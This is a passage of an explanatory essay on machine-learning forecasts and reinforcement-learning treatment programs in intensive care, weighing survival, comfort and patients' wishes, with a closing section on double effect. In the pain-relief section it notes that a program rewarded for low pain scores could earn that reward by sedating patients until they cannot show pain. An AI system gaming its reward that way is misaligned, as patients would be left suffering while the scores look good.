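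Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the most convincing test of a forecast to be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers compare the outcomes of patients whose doctors have access to the model with those of patients whose doctors do not. In the worked example, such a trial would reveal the 20 deaths at once, because comparable patients of doctors without the model would still be alive. Pennsylvania and Duke ran similar trials of forecasts used to prompt conversations. A trial of forecasts used to inform decisions to withdraw treatment would need far more patients to detect a small number of avoidable deaths, and it would have to measure survivors' condition as well as survival.

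Where a trial is impossible, a hospital can track treatment and survival alongside accuracy, separately for groups of patients who might be especially at risk. If the model's accuracy improves in the same months as withdrawals of treatment increase, the hospital should investigate why. Comparisons over time are weak evidence because other practices change too, but they are better than tracking the AUC alone, which is mostly what American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring suggests.

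Hospitals can also run a model silently, as the Pennsylvania clinics did during their control periods, when no clinician saw its scores. This measures the model's accuracy before its scores can influence anyone. It does not solve the whole problem, because doctors were already making their own forecasts and withdrawing treatment. If they nearly always stopped treatment for patients with a certain kind of stroke, those patients nearly always died, and a model trained on the records will predict death for the next such patient.

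A different kind of model goes at this more directly. An ordinary mortality model estimates Martin's chance of survival given whatever doctors usually did for patients like him. What his doctors need is a pair of numbers: his chance if he has dialysis and his chance if he does not. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. In symbols, with *Y*₁ the outcome under treatment and *Y*₀ the outcome without it, the useful quantity is

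P(*Y*₁ = survival | *X*) − P(*Y*₀ = survival | *X*)

If Martin's risk of death with dialysis is 80%, his risk without it might be nearly the same, in which case dialysis would achieve little, or it might be 100%, in which case dialysis is his only chance. Doctors can't tell which is true from the 80% figure alone. Estimating the difference is hard because developers need records of similar patients who did and did not have the treatment, and they have to account for why doctors chose as they did. If almost all patients like Martin had dialysis, or almost none did, the records can't support an estimate, and a well-designed model should not give one.

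Intensive care doctors can avoid some of these problems with a time-limited trial of treatment. They start the dialysis, agree with the family on a date for review, perhaps five days ahead, and decide in advance what would count as improvement. Martin's response then gives them information that no forecast on the fourth day could contain. The trial also means five more days of sedation and tubes, which is a heavy burden if he is one of the 80.

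## Survival as the objective in intensive care

With a mortality forecast, Martin's doctors still choose the treatment themselves. Other programs recommend treatments, and most of those for intensive care are designed to keep the patient alive. That is a sensible aim for a man who arrived yesterday with an infection that antibiotics might cure. It becomes less obviously right the longer he stays and the less of his old life he can expect to get back.

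Intensive care suits machine advice in several ways. Martin's blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and his monitors and blood tests produce more numbers than a doctor can keep in mind. Doctors also treat similar patients quite differently. In septic shock they usually start with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may add another, vasopressin, if that isn't enough. Guidelines are vague about when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors at one Boston hospital gave vasopressin to nearly half of such patients, while doctors at 18 Pennsylvania hospitals gave it to 24% and waited until the norepinephrine dose was about twice as high. Some of this variation must come from differences between the patients. But if some doctors are getting better results than others, a program that compares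 thousands of records might identify what they do differently.

### Alerts that summon a team

The simplest programs of this kind run on ordinary wards and are meant to get a patient like Martin seen before he needs a ventilator. They keep recalculating each patient's risk of sudden decline and alert staff when it is high. Hospitals use these tools widely, but Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) noted that there was little information on how the competing products compare.

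Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a large New Jersey study, published in 2026, in which 11 hospitals introduced automatic alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that comes with a widely used hospital records system. Pennic's *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (2026) reports that the score combines 31 items from the record and that the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, a message goes straight to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on the wards.

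The study included 23,132 high-risk patients. After the change, the team saw patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. From a starting risk of 23.1%, that would lower the risk to about 19.8%, a fall roughly a quarter smaller than the unadjusted one.

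A before-and-after comparison cannot prove the benefit, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Deaths in hospital can fall simply because more dying patients leave for hospice, which may be good for them but does not mean that they survived. The study shows that deaths fell when these hospitals adopted the whole package, including staff training, and the researchers credit the package, not the algorithm alone.

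Studies with stronger designs have given mixed results. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used the same index in one hospital and compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be about equally ill. The rate of escalation, which combined rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, was 10.4 percentage points lower in those just above. Fewer calls counted as success here, whereas in New Jersey more visits from the response team did, and neither figure is a good measure of how the patients fared.

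The best evidence of fewer deaths comes from the CONCERN trial, which tested a program that analyses nurses' documentation. The trial randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the program and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled six smaller trials of several kinds of surveillance, with 13,716 observations. For predictive models, they estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22 and rated their confidence in it as very low. The interval, from 0.61 to 2.31, is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

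Weaker study designs can mislead in a way that matters particularly for dying patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with flagged patients whom they did not. The reassessed group had about half as many cardiac arrests on the ward and fewer deaths. But staff may have left some patients alone because comfort care had already been agreed, and those patients' deaths would make usual care look worse. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a stepped-wedge randomised trial, the design used in Pennsylvania, which avoids this problem.

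Alert systems usually account for a patient's wishes simply by excluding patients who are already receiving comfort care. Pennic reports that the New Jersey software blocks alerts for these patients, and DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, changed its own alerts to do the same. This works only if someone has entered the right order. If Ruth were in hospital and had told only her oncologist that she wanted comfort, a drop in her blood pressure could still bring a critical care team to her bed.

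The team's visit can also be an occasion to ask patients about their wishes. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), a British before-and-after study, reports that deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 after automatic alerts began, while orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. The design is too weak to show that the alerts caused either change, but better survival and more limits on treatment can evidently occur together.

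### How a program learns to treat septic shock

An alert brings someone to the bedside but does not recommend what to do there. To build systems that recommend treatment hour by hour, researchers mostly use reinforcement learning, a method that learns a rule for successive decisions by maximising a numerical reward.

Take Martin at eight in the morning. His *state* is the set of numbers that describe him at that moment, such as his age, his blood pressure, his dose of norepinephrine and the lactate in his blood, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The *action* is what his doctors do in the next hour, for example start vasopressin or hold off. By nine o'clock he is in a new state, and the program scores the hour that has passed using a formula its developers wrote. The score is the *reward*, and the formula is the reward function. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every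 possible state, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected total

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the first hour, *r*₂ for the second, and so on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With hourly steps and *γ* = 0.99, a reward five days away counts about 30% as much as an immediate one. With *γ* = 0.95 it counts about 0.2% as much, so a death on the fifth day would barely affect the program's choices.

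Many programs find the policy by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. They begin with a rough guess and repeatedly replace it with

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← average of [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *s*′ is the state that followed and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. Round by round, credit for a good outcome passes back to the earlier decisions that tended to lead to it. The finished policy picks whichever action has the higher *Q*.

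The program cannot learn by trial and error, as a chess program can, because nobody may test potentially fatal doses on Martin. It has to learn from the records of past patients, a method called offline reinforcement learning. As with estimates of survival with and without dialysis, its estimate of an action's effect is only a guess if doctors hardly ever took that action in patients like him. Because the program picks the action with the highest estimate, it is especially likely to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

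The same restriction makes a new policy hard to test. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have:

estimated value = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *G*ᵢ is patient *i*'s total reward and *w*ᵢ measures how well the treatment matched. If the policy always gives a single definite recommendation, one departure from it reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy in 90% of hours, independently from one hour to the next. Only about 12% of patients would then have 20 matching hours in a row, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. They are also likely to be the straightforward cases, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website where intensive care doctors review new research.

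The AI Clinician of 2018, the best-known early attempt, learned from old records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in sepsis. It treated each four-hour block as one decision, and its reward was +100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died. Its developers concluded that its choices were better on average than doctors' choices. Critics replied that this estimate depended on the minority of patients whose treatment had matched the program's recommendations, and that doctors had acted on information missing from the records. Four hours is also a long time in septic shock. The AI Clinician is now mostly of historical interest, but later programs have faced the same objections.

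### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

Kalimouttou and colleagues' work, known as OVISS, asked a narrower question, which was when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They used records of 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 American hospitals. The program learned from 3,608 of these patients, at five California hospitals, and the researchers then tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 others. It made one yes-or-no decision an hour for up to five days. The Bottom Line lists the points in its reward function:

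| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient survives another hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to a set level within four hours | +1 |
| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| The organ failure score improves over the next six hours | +3 |
| The patient dies | −20 |

In the outside hospitals, the learned policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The policy also recommended starting it earlier (a median of four hours into shock, against five) and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). When the policy recommended vasopressin for a patient whose doctors also gave it, the starting hours matched only 14% of the time.

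Patients were less likely to die in hospital when their treatment matched the policy (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Their odds of needing dialysis were about half as high, and their odds of needing a ventilator were the same. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeds a set level, did worse than what doctors had done.

The odds ratio compares patients whose treatment happened to match the program's advice, which no doctor had seen, with patients whose treatment did not. The two groups may have differed in ways the records don't show, such as how quickly a surgeon drained an abscess. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, is a causal claim that the study cannot support. Natalie Achamallah, the intensive care physician interviewed for the article, was more careful on one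 point, saying that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

Decisions to limit treatment could produce some of the association. Suppose a family tells the doctors that a patient would not want further treatment. The doctors hold off on vasopressin, the patient dies, and the records show a death after a departure from the policy. None of the program's listed inputs would reveal the conversation. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because doctors tend to save vasopressin for their sickest patients.

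A statistic called the E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain everything. For a risk ratio *R* above 1 it equals

*R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

When deaths are this common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, which gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor that made both death and a departure from the policy about 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the whole result. That is not a very strong factor by the standards of intensive care.

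Some of Kalimouttou and colleagues' checks were reassuring. For example, they repeated the analysis with an outcome that the drug could not plausibly affect (whether death fell in an odd- or even-numbered hour) and found no significant association. But the main result lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in septic shock had found no significant reduction in deaths, though those trials may have tested the drug too late or in the wrong patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials of their policy before anyone uses it at the bedside.

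The Bottom Line objects that the points look arbitrary and reflect neither clinical absolutes nor patients' preferences. It calculates that a patient well enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns the same for survival as one who dies there after 44 hours. By the same arithmetic, someone who dies at the end of the fifth day earns 120 − 20 = 100 points, while someone who recovers and leaves after two days earns 48. Discounting narrows this gap but does not close it, though the points for improving organs would favour the patient who recovered. A program that decides only about vasopressin has little power to prolong dying, but the same points would be a worse guide for one that also controlled the ventilator and dialysis.

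### Mortality as the test of a reward

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) argues against dropping the hourly points and going back to +100 and −100, although it regards mortality as the ultimate outcome. Patients may survive poor decisions if they are robust, or die after excellent ones if they are very sick, so a program that sees only how each stay ended will learn false lessons about which decisions led there. It may also learn to keep patients alive through aggressive treatment because its score leaves out the burdens of that treatment. The paper proposes giving the program something else to maximise and using mortality afterwards to judge the reward function.

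Their alternative, medR, scores each hour as

*r* = *γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) − *λ* × (intensity of treatment)

where Φ measures how close the patient's important readings are to normal, with less credit for readings that are out of date, and *λ* sets the penalty for heavy treatment. If we ignore discounting, the Φ terms cancel from one hour to the next, and the total for a stay is the final Φ minus the first Φ, minus *λ* times all the treatment given. Keeping a patient stable but no better therefore earns nothing. A language model writes many candidate formulas of this kind, and the researchers choose among them partly by how closely the total reward tracks survival.

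Xu and colleagues tested the idea on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. In sepsis, the policy trained on the best medR reward had an estimated value of −12.4, against −45.3 for the policy trained on survival alone. The gap was smaller for ventilation and almost absent for dialysis (−34.7 against −35.0, with wide intervals). These values come from old records, scored with a reward that another language model wrote, so they do not show that more patients would have lived.

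The argument about learning is still persuasive, because death comes too late and depends on too many other things for a program to learn from it which dose at three in the morning was wrong. But under this scheme mortality still determines which reward function is chosen, so the aim is still survival, pursued by a different method. The penalty for intensity is closer to something a patient might care about, and some other researchers' rewards include pain. However, medR's penalty depends on doses, and developers set its weight without asking Martin.

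### Objectives learned from clinical notes

Instead of writing a reward by hand, researchers can try to extract one from what doctors have already written about their patients. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, did this with 25,370 intensive care stays. A language model read the discharge summary, the account a doctor writes when a hospital stay ends, and rated each stay from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired stays with different ratings and trained a reward function to give the better-rated stay the higher total. If the totals for two stays are *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the model takes the probability that the first is preferable to be

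P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)))

so a large gap in reward stands for near certainty.

This captures more than survival, whereas a reward based only on mortality gives the same score to a patient who leaves hospital walking and one who leaves permanently dependent on a ventilator. Agreement with Tan and colleagues' policy was associated with lower mortality about as strongly as agreement with a policy trained on survival alone, and more strongly with days free of organ support and lower doses of fluids and drugs. These are again associations in old records.

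The preferences that the system learns belong mostly to people other than the patient. A doctor decides what goes into the summary, and the researchers wrote the scale that the language model is instructed to use. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the model applies the scale as doctors would, but no patients took part in the check, so it doesn't show whether patients would accept the scale.

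That scale ranks every death below every survival. A death after a long decline scores 2. Survival with catastrophic and irreversible brain damage scores 3, as does discharge to hospice or comfort care, and both are listed under survival with a "poor outcome". If Ruth were admitted with sepsis, recovered enough to go home, and spent her last two months there with hospice support, as she had asked, her stay would probably score 3. Even if Martin had told friends that he would rather die than live without awareness, keeping him alive in that condition would score higher than letting him die.

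A discharge summary may well record what the patient said they wanted. The instructions cover the quality and success of treatment, but not whether the result was one the patient wanted. Researchers could fairly easily add that criterion for patients whose wishes are in the notes, but they would still have to decide how to rate everybody else.

### When survival is a fair stand-in

For many patients in intensive care, survival is a good proxy for what they want. A healthy 30-year-old with septic shock from a kidney infection almost certainly wants to live, can expect to recover, and would not expect her doctors to question her at length about her values while her blood pressure was falling. If a program could reliably improve her chances of survival, her doctors would need a strong reason not to use it.

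To see where the proxy fails, set the value of a good recovery at 1 and of death at 0, and let *q* be the value the patient puts on surviving in some condition he dreads. It can be negative if he considers that condition worse than death. If a treatment raises the chance of a good recovery by *g* and the chance of the dreaded condition by *d*, its expected benefit to him is

*g* + *qd*

A reward for survival alone counts *g* + *d*, as if *q* were always 1. The figures below are invented, in percentage points, to show how much this matters for three decisions:

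| Decision | *g* | *d* | Benefit if *q* = 1 | Benefit if *q* = 0.5 | Benefit if *q* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier vasopressin on the first day | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Dialysis on the fourth day | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Long-term ventilation after severe brain damage | 1 | 19 | 20 | 10.5 | −8.5 |

Martin's view of disability makes little difference to the decision about vasopressin, because most of the extra survivors recover well. A program that maximises survival could advise on the timing of the drug knowing only that he has not refused this kind of treatment. Long-term ventilation has the largest gain in survival of the three, so it would rank highest on a survival reward, but it is the one that a patient with *q* = −0.5 should refuse.

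Filling in such a table for a real patient requires information about how survivors live, which is often missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' later cognitive or physical function. A program trained on whether patients left hospital alive cannot estimate *g* and *d* separately, however many records it has.

There is still a case for survival as the default when nobody knows *q*. Death cannot be reversed, while a survivor who finds his life unbearable may be able to refuse further treatment later. People also adapt to disabilities they once thought they could not live with, so a healthy man's remark about ventilators may be a poor guide to how he would feel on one. These arguments are strong on Martin's first day. They weaken if he is unlikely ever to regain the capacity to refuse treatment, because then he will probably never be able to correct the mistake if treating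 him was wrong.

When doctors know what a patient objects to, they should limit their use of a survival-based program accordingly. If Martin's sister finds a letter in which he says he would accept a few weeks of intensive care but never permanent dependence on machines, his doctors can still use the program to adjust his drugs during those weeks. They should not use its ranking to decide whether to go on after that, because they now have information about *q* that the program cannot use.

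## Comfort as an objective and its weight against survival

A developer who wants a program to do more than keep Martin alive has to give it another objective, and the obvious candidate is his comfort. The program then needs an estimate of how much he is suffering from hour to hour, and a value for how much risk to his life a given amount of relief is worth.

### Pain in patients who cannot report it

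A death happens once and the hospital records its date, but pain is harder to record because it can change within minutes and only the patient feels it. Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues (2026), in *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients*, distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, the nervous system's response to something that damages tissue or threatens to. The two do not always occur together. Of 18 conscious patients in their study, seven said they felt no pain while staff cleared their mouth or airway by suction, which many patients find very painful. The reference standard for pain is therefore what the patient reports.

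When patients can't report pain, nurses look for signs of it. The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) gives up to two points each for facial expression, body movement, muscle tension, and either fighting the ventilator or, in patients without one, making sounds. A score of three or more out of eight usually counts as significant pain. Heavy sedation and paralysing drugs remove these signs, so a patient given them would score zero even in severe pain. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* notes that nurses cannot use the scale on such patients.

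Comfort covers more than pain. Martin may also be thirsty, short of breath or frightened. Shahiri and colleagues asked 16 conscious patients how distressing they found suctioning, and 11 reported distress, with a median score of 7 out of 10.

### Automated pain assessment

Nurses cannot watch patients all the time. *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 43% of intensive care units assessed sedation and pain relief less often than every four hours. A camera could monitor patients continuously. Cui and colleagues filmed 61 patients in a Beijing unit for a minute at a time while staff scored their pain on the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). Software measured small facial movements, such as a lowered brow or tightened eyelids, and a neural network learned which sequences went with higher scores.

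The network distinguished severe pain from no pain with 85% accuracy, and mild pain from no pain with 71%. Answering "no pain" every time would have been right in about 56% of these recordings, so the network's skill at detecting mild pain is modest. It learned to reproduce staff ratings, which depend partly on the patient's face. The study also excluded the patients who most need such a tool: those with a breathing tube, deep sedation, delirium or dementia, and anyone unable to report pain.

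PainChek, a commercial app, is already widely used. It scans the face for three seconds for nine movements linked to pain, and a carer then ticks any of 33 other signs, such as moaning. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and Britain who could not reliably report pain. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), an American study of 103 residents, found that the app agreed with an older observation scale, the Abbey Pain Scale, in 93% of cases without pain but only 69% of cases with mild pain. Two of the study's five authors work for the company behind the app.

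The app did less well in hospital. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested it on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. When the patients were at rest, 86% of the app's assessments were "no pain". PAINAD, a standard scale, found no pain in 60% of the patients, and the Abbey scale in 57%. The app's scores rose and fell with PAINAD's, more closely after patients had moved (correlation 0.79) than at rest (0.53). Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable. That seems fair for ranking patients, but the app's cut-off for "no pain" may be too high for hospital wards, and a program that gave drugs based on it could leave many people in pain. The study also excluded patients who were about to die.

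Other devices measure the body's involuntary reactions. Heart rate alone is a poor guide to pain, and Shahiri and colleagues found no clear relation between the two. They tested the Nociception Level index, which combines heart rate and its variability with pulse strength, sweating and skin temperature, all measured at a fingertip. The median index rose to 26 out of 100 during suctioning, compared with 9 while a blood pressure cuff inflated. In the 18 patients who could report pain, the index correlated fairly well with their reports (0.65). In the 21 who could not, it was about the same whether the CPOT indicated significant pain (24) or not (20).

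The sample was small, which may explain that last result. The index or the CPOT may also fail in less conscious patients, and without a report from the patient there is no independent way to tell. Bonvecchio, Vailati and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, found the index more accurate than ordinary vital signs in sedated patients, some of them paralysed, but this was a pilot study in a group for whom they say no reliable pain monitor exists. The probe also gave no usable signal in nine of the 53 patients whom Shahiri and colleagues enrolled, and they had already excluded people in shock on high doses of norepinephrine, a group that may well include Martin.

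*Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment* lists obstacles to routine use that include a lack of robust clinical validation and uncertain performance in people with neurological or cognitive impairment. Cui and colleagues want their system to alert nurses to possible pain without replacing the nurses' judgment. This is a sensible use even for a mediocre detector, because a nurse then checks the patient. If a program instead used the detector's pain score as its target when setting drug doses, errors in the score would directly affect the doses.

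### A program rewarded for relieving pain

Researchers have built such programs from old records. The largest study is *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026), which used 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults to train its programs. They recommend hourly doses of opioids such as morphine, which relieve pain, and of three sedatives (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine). Earlier studies covered at most 6,843 stays, and none included survival in the reward.

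The method is offline reinforcement learning, as in the sepsis programs, with an added penalty for straying far from the doses doctors gave. The reward for each hour is

*r* = −*w*ₚ × (pain / maximum pain) / *T* − *w*ₘ × *D*

where *T* is the length of the stay in hours. *D* is 1 in the last hour if the patient died in intensive care or within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore discounting, a whole stay scores minus *w*ₚ times the average pain, minus *w*ₘ if the patient died. Because the formula averages the pain, three weeks of moderate pain cost no more than two days of it, which few patients would accept as a measure of their comfort.

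Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one policy on pain alone (*w*ₘ = 0) and a joint policy with *w*ₘ ten times as large as *w*ₚ. On stays held back from training, they measured how closely doctors' actual doses had matched each policy, and whether closer agreement went with more or fewer deaths:

| | Pain-only policy | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between agreement and death | 0.119 | −0.316 |
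| Correlation between agreement and recorded pain | Negative | More strongly negative |
| Doses for patients with more illnesses, relative to doctors' doses | More opioid, less propofol | Less opioid, more propofol |

Patients were somewhat more likely to die when their doctors' dosing matched the pain-only policy, and less likely to die when it matched the joint policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara suggest that a program may need to include survival in its objective to be safe, even when its main purpose is pain relief. In principle, this is hard to dispute, because a reward for low pain does not account for survival, and too much opioid can stop a frail patient's breathing.

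The correlations are much weaker evidence that the pain-only policy would kill people. Doctors often give patients more opioids because the patients are dying. When a family and a doctor agree to stop life-sustaining treatment, the staff remove the breathing tube and give morphine for breathlessness and pain. The records then contain high opioid doses, little pain and a death, and a program rewarded only for low pain will learn to imitate that treatment.

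An invented example shows how much this could matter. It has 2,000 stays in which opioids have no effect on survival. In 100 of them, the patient receives comfort care only, gets a high dose of opioids, and dies. The other 1,900 are split evenly between high and low doses, and 10% of patients die in each half. In total, 195 of 1,050 patients on high doses die (19%), compared with 95 of 950 on low doses (10%). Although the opioids caused none of the deaths, the correlation between a high dose and death is 0.12, almost exactly what the study found for the pain-only policy.

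Romero-Hernández and Camara do not describe removing comfort-only stays from the data, though they acknowledge this kind of bias, known as confounding by indication. Comfort care is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the correlation is larger for the joint policy. But the pain-only policy also tended towards the doses typical of patients with many illnesses, who die more often anyway. An obvious next test would be to remove the comfort-only stays and rerun the analysis.

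The results for pain are also odd. A policy trained only to reduce pain should reduce it at least as well as one that also has to protect survival, yet agreement with the joint policy was more strongly associated with low pain. Perhaps agreement with the joint policy mainly reflects better health, since healthier patients hurt less and live longer. Another possible explanation is sedation. The joint policy gave sicker patients more propofol, which makes people unconscious without doing much for pain, and a program rewarded for low pain scores can earn that reward by making patients unable to show pain. The researchers also filled gaps in the records by carrying earlier readings forward and then by statistical estimation, so some of the pain scores for unconscious patients may be guesses.

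### What a weight of ten means

Suppose Ruth is in intensive care with a chest infection and severe pain from the cancer in her bones. Her doctors can treat her cautiously (option X) or give much stronger relief that carries some risk to her breathing (option Y). The numbers are invented, with average pain on a scale from 0 to 1. Set the weight on pain to 1 and call the weight on death *w*. Each option then scores

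−(average pain) − *w* × (risk of death)

| | Average pain | Risk of death | Score at *w* = 10 | Score at *w* = 8 | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0.6 | 0.30 | −3.6 | −3.0 | −0.90 |
| Option Y | 0.2 | 0.35 | −3.7 | −3.0 | −0.55 |

At *w* = 10 the program recommends X, and at *w* = 1 it recommends Y. The recommendation changes at *w* = 8, where the gain in comfort (0.4) equals the weighted added risk (0.05 × 8). Ruth, who puts comfort first, would probably choose Y without much hesitation, but the joint policy sets the ratio at ten, so following it would mean choosing X against her preference.

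Average pain can fall by at most 1, from the worst possible pain throughout the stay to none. With a weight of ten on death, even that much relief could never justify raising the risk of death by more than ten percentage points. The penalty for death is the same whether the patient loses 30 years of life or six weeks.

For Martin on his first day, ten may well be reasonable. Most people who expect to recover would put up with several bad days for a five-point higher chance of survival. A weight below 1 would be strange for almost anyone, because the program would then rank a certain, painless death above survival after a very painful stay. Romero-Hernández and Camara set the weight on death above the weight on pain largely for this reason. But their choice of ten in particular had little to do with patients. They tried several weights along with technical settings such as the learning rate,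 and chose the final settings by how small the networks' errors were on validation data.

Discounting further obscures the real trade-off. The study discounts rewards by 1% an hour, and the penalty for a death comes at the end of the stay. At the start of a five-day stay with steady pain, the effective ratio is only about 5, which would favour option Y, while for a one-day stay it is nearly 9, which would favour X. The weight on a patient's life therefore depends on how long she is expected to stay, and it is hard to see an ethical reason for that.

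### Relief that may shorten life

Option Y raises the question of whether a doctor may relieve pain in a way that could hasten death. The traditional answer is the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least indifferent.
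2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the person to keep the harm as small as possible. A doctor who gives Ruth a strong painkiller and accepts some added risk can meet all these conditions. A doctor who gives her an overdose so that death will end the pain fails the second and third. Someone who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine would fail the fourth, even if he sincerely intended only relief.

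The weight *w* represents only the proportionality condition. A score of this kind is the same whether a death was a side effect of the relief or the means of achieving it. A program also has no intentions to assess, so the doctor who follows its advice must meet the other conditions, and she can do so only if she knows what the recommended dose is for.

The best-known application of the doctrine, to morphine for dying patients, rests largely on a factual mistake. Research reviewed in the encyclopedia entry finds that opioids rarely slow breathing dangerously when doctors adjust the dose carefully, and that they do not normally hasten death. The mistaken belief has probably left a good deal of pain untreated. At home or in a hospice, Ruth would seldom face a choice like X or Y, because she could have good relief with little or no effect on her survival. In *Opioids, double effect, and the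 prospects of hastening death*, Reed replies that the doctrine is still relevant because it also covers acts that only risk a grave harm. This applies to option Y, which adds five percentage points of risk without making death certain.

Critics also question the principle itself. If two doctors give the same dose to the same kind of patient with the same result, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, sees no reason why one acted permissibly and the other did not. Intentions are also hard to establish. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so people who conclude that the doctor "intended" the death may only be restating a moral judgment they had already made.

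In medicine, the patient's consent seems to explain much of what the doctrine of double effect is meant to explain. If Ruth wants to live until the wedding in May, a doctor may not shorten her life out of kindness. If she would welcome an earlier death, it arguably doesn't harm her, so the doctrine has no harm to excuse. A defender of the doctrine can answer that consent doesn't settle everything. Many people believe Ruth may refuse a ventilator but her doctor may not kill her at her request, and the difference between aiming at a death and accepting one helps explain why.

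Palliative sedation is a harder case for the doctrine. *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the monitored, proportionate use of drugs intended to reduce consciousness, to relieve suffering that nothing else can. The paper estimates that it precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe. The framework recommends that doctors use the lowest dose that gives adequate relief, and light or intermittent sedation where that is enough. It also requires that the aim be to relieve suffering and not to shorten life.

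Some patients under continuous deep sedation receive no artificial food or fluids, which will kill them unless they are already close to death. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on double effect to defend this practice in Vacco v. Quill (1997). *The Double Life of Double Effect* (McIntyre 2004) argues for separating the traditional doctrine from other things people may mean when they say that a death was not intended. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock had objected that the doctrine, if applied consistently, would forbid the practice, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death, yet they noted that medicine and law generally accept it. The patient's right to refuse treatment, including fluids, is a firmer justification.

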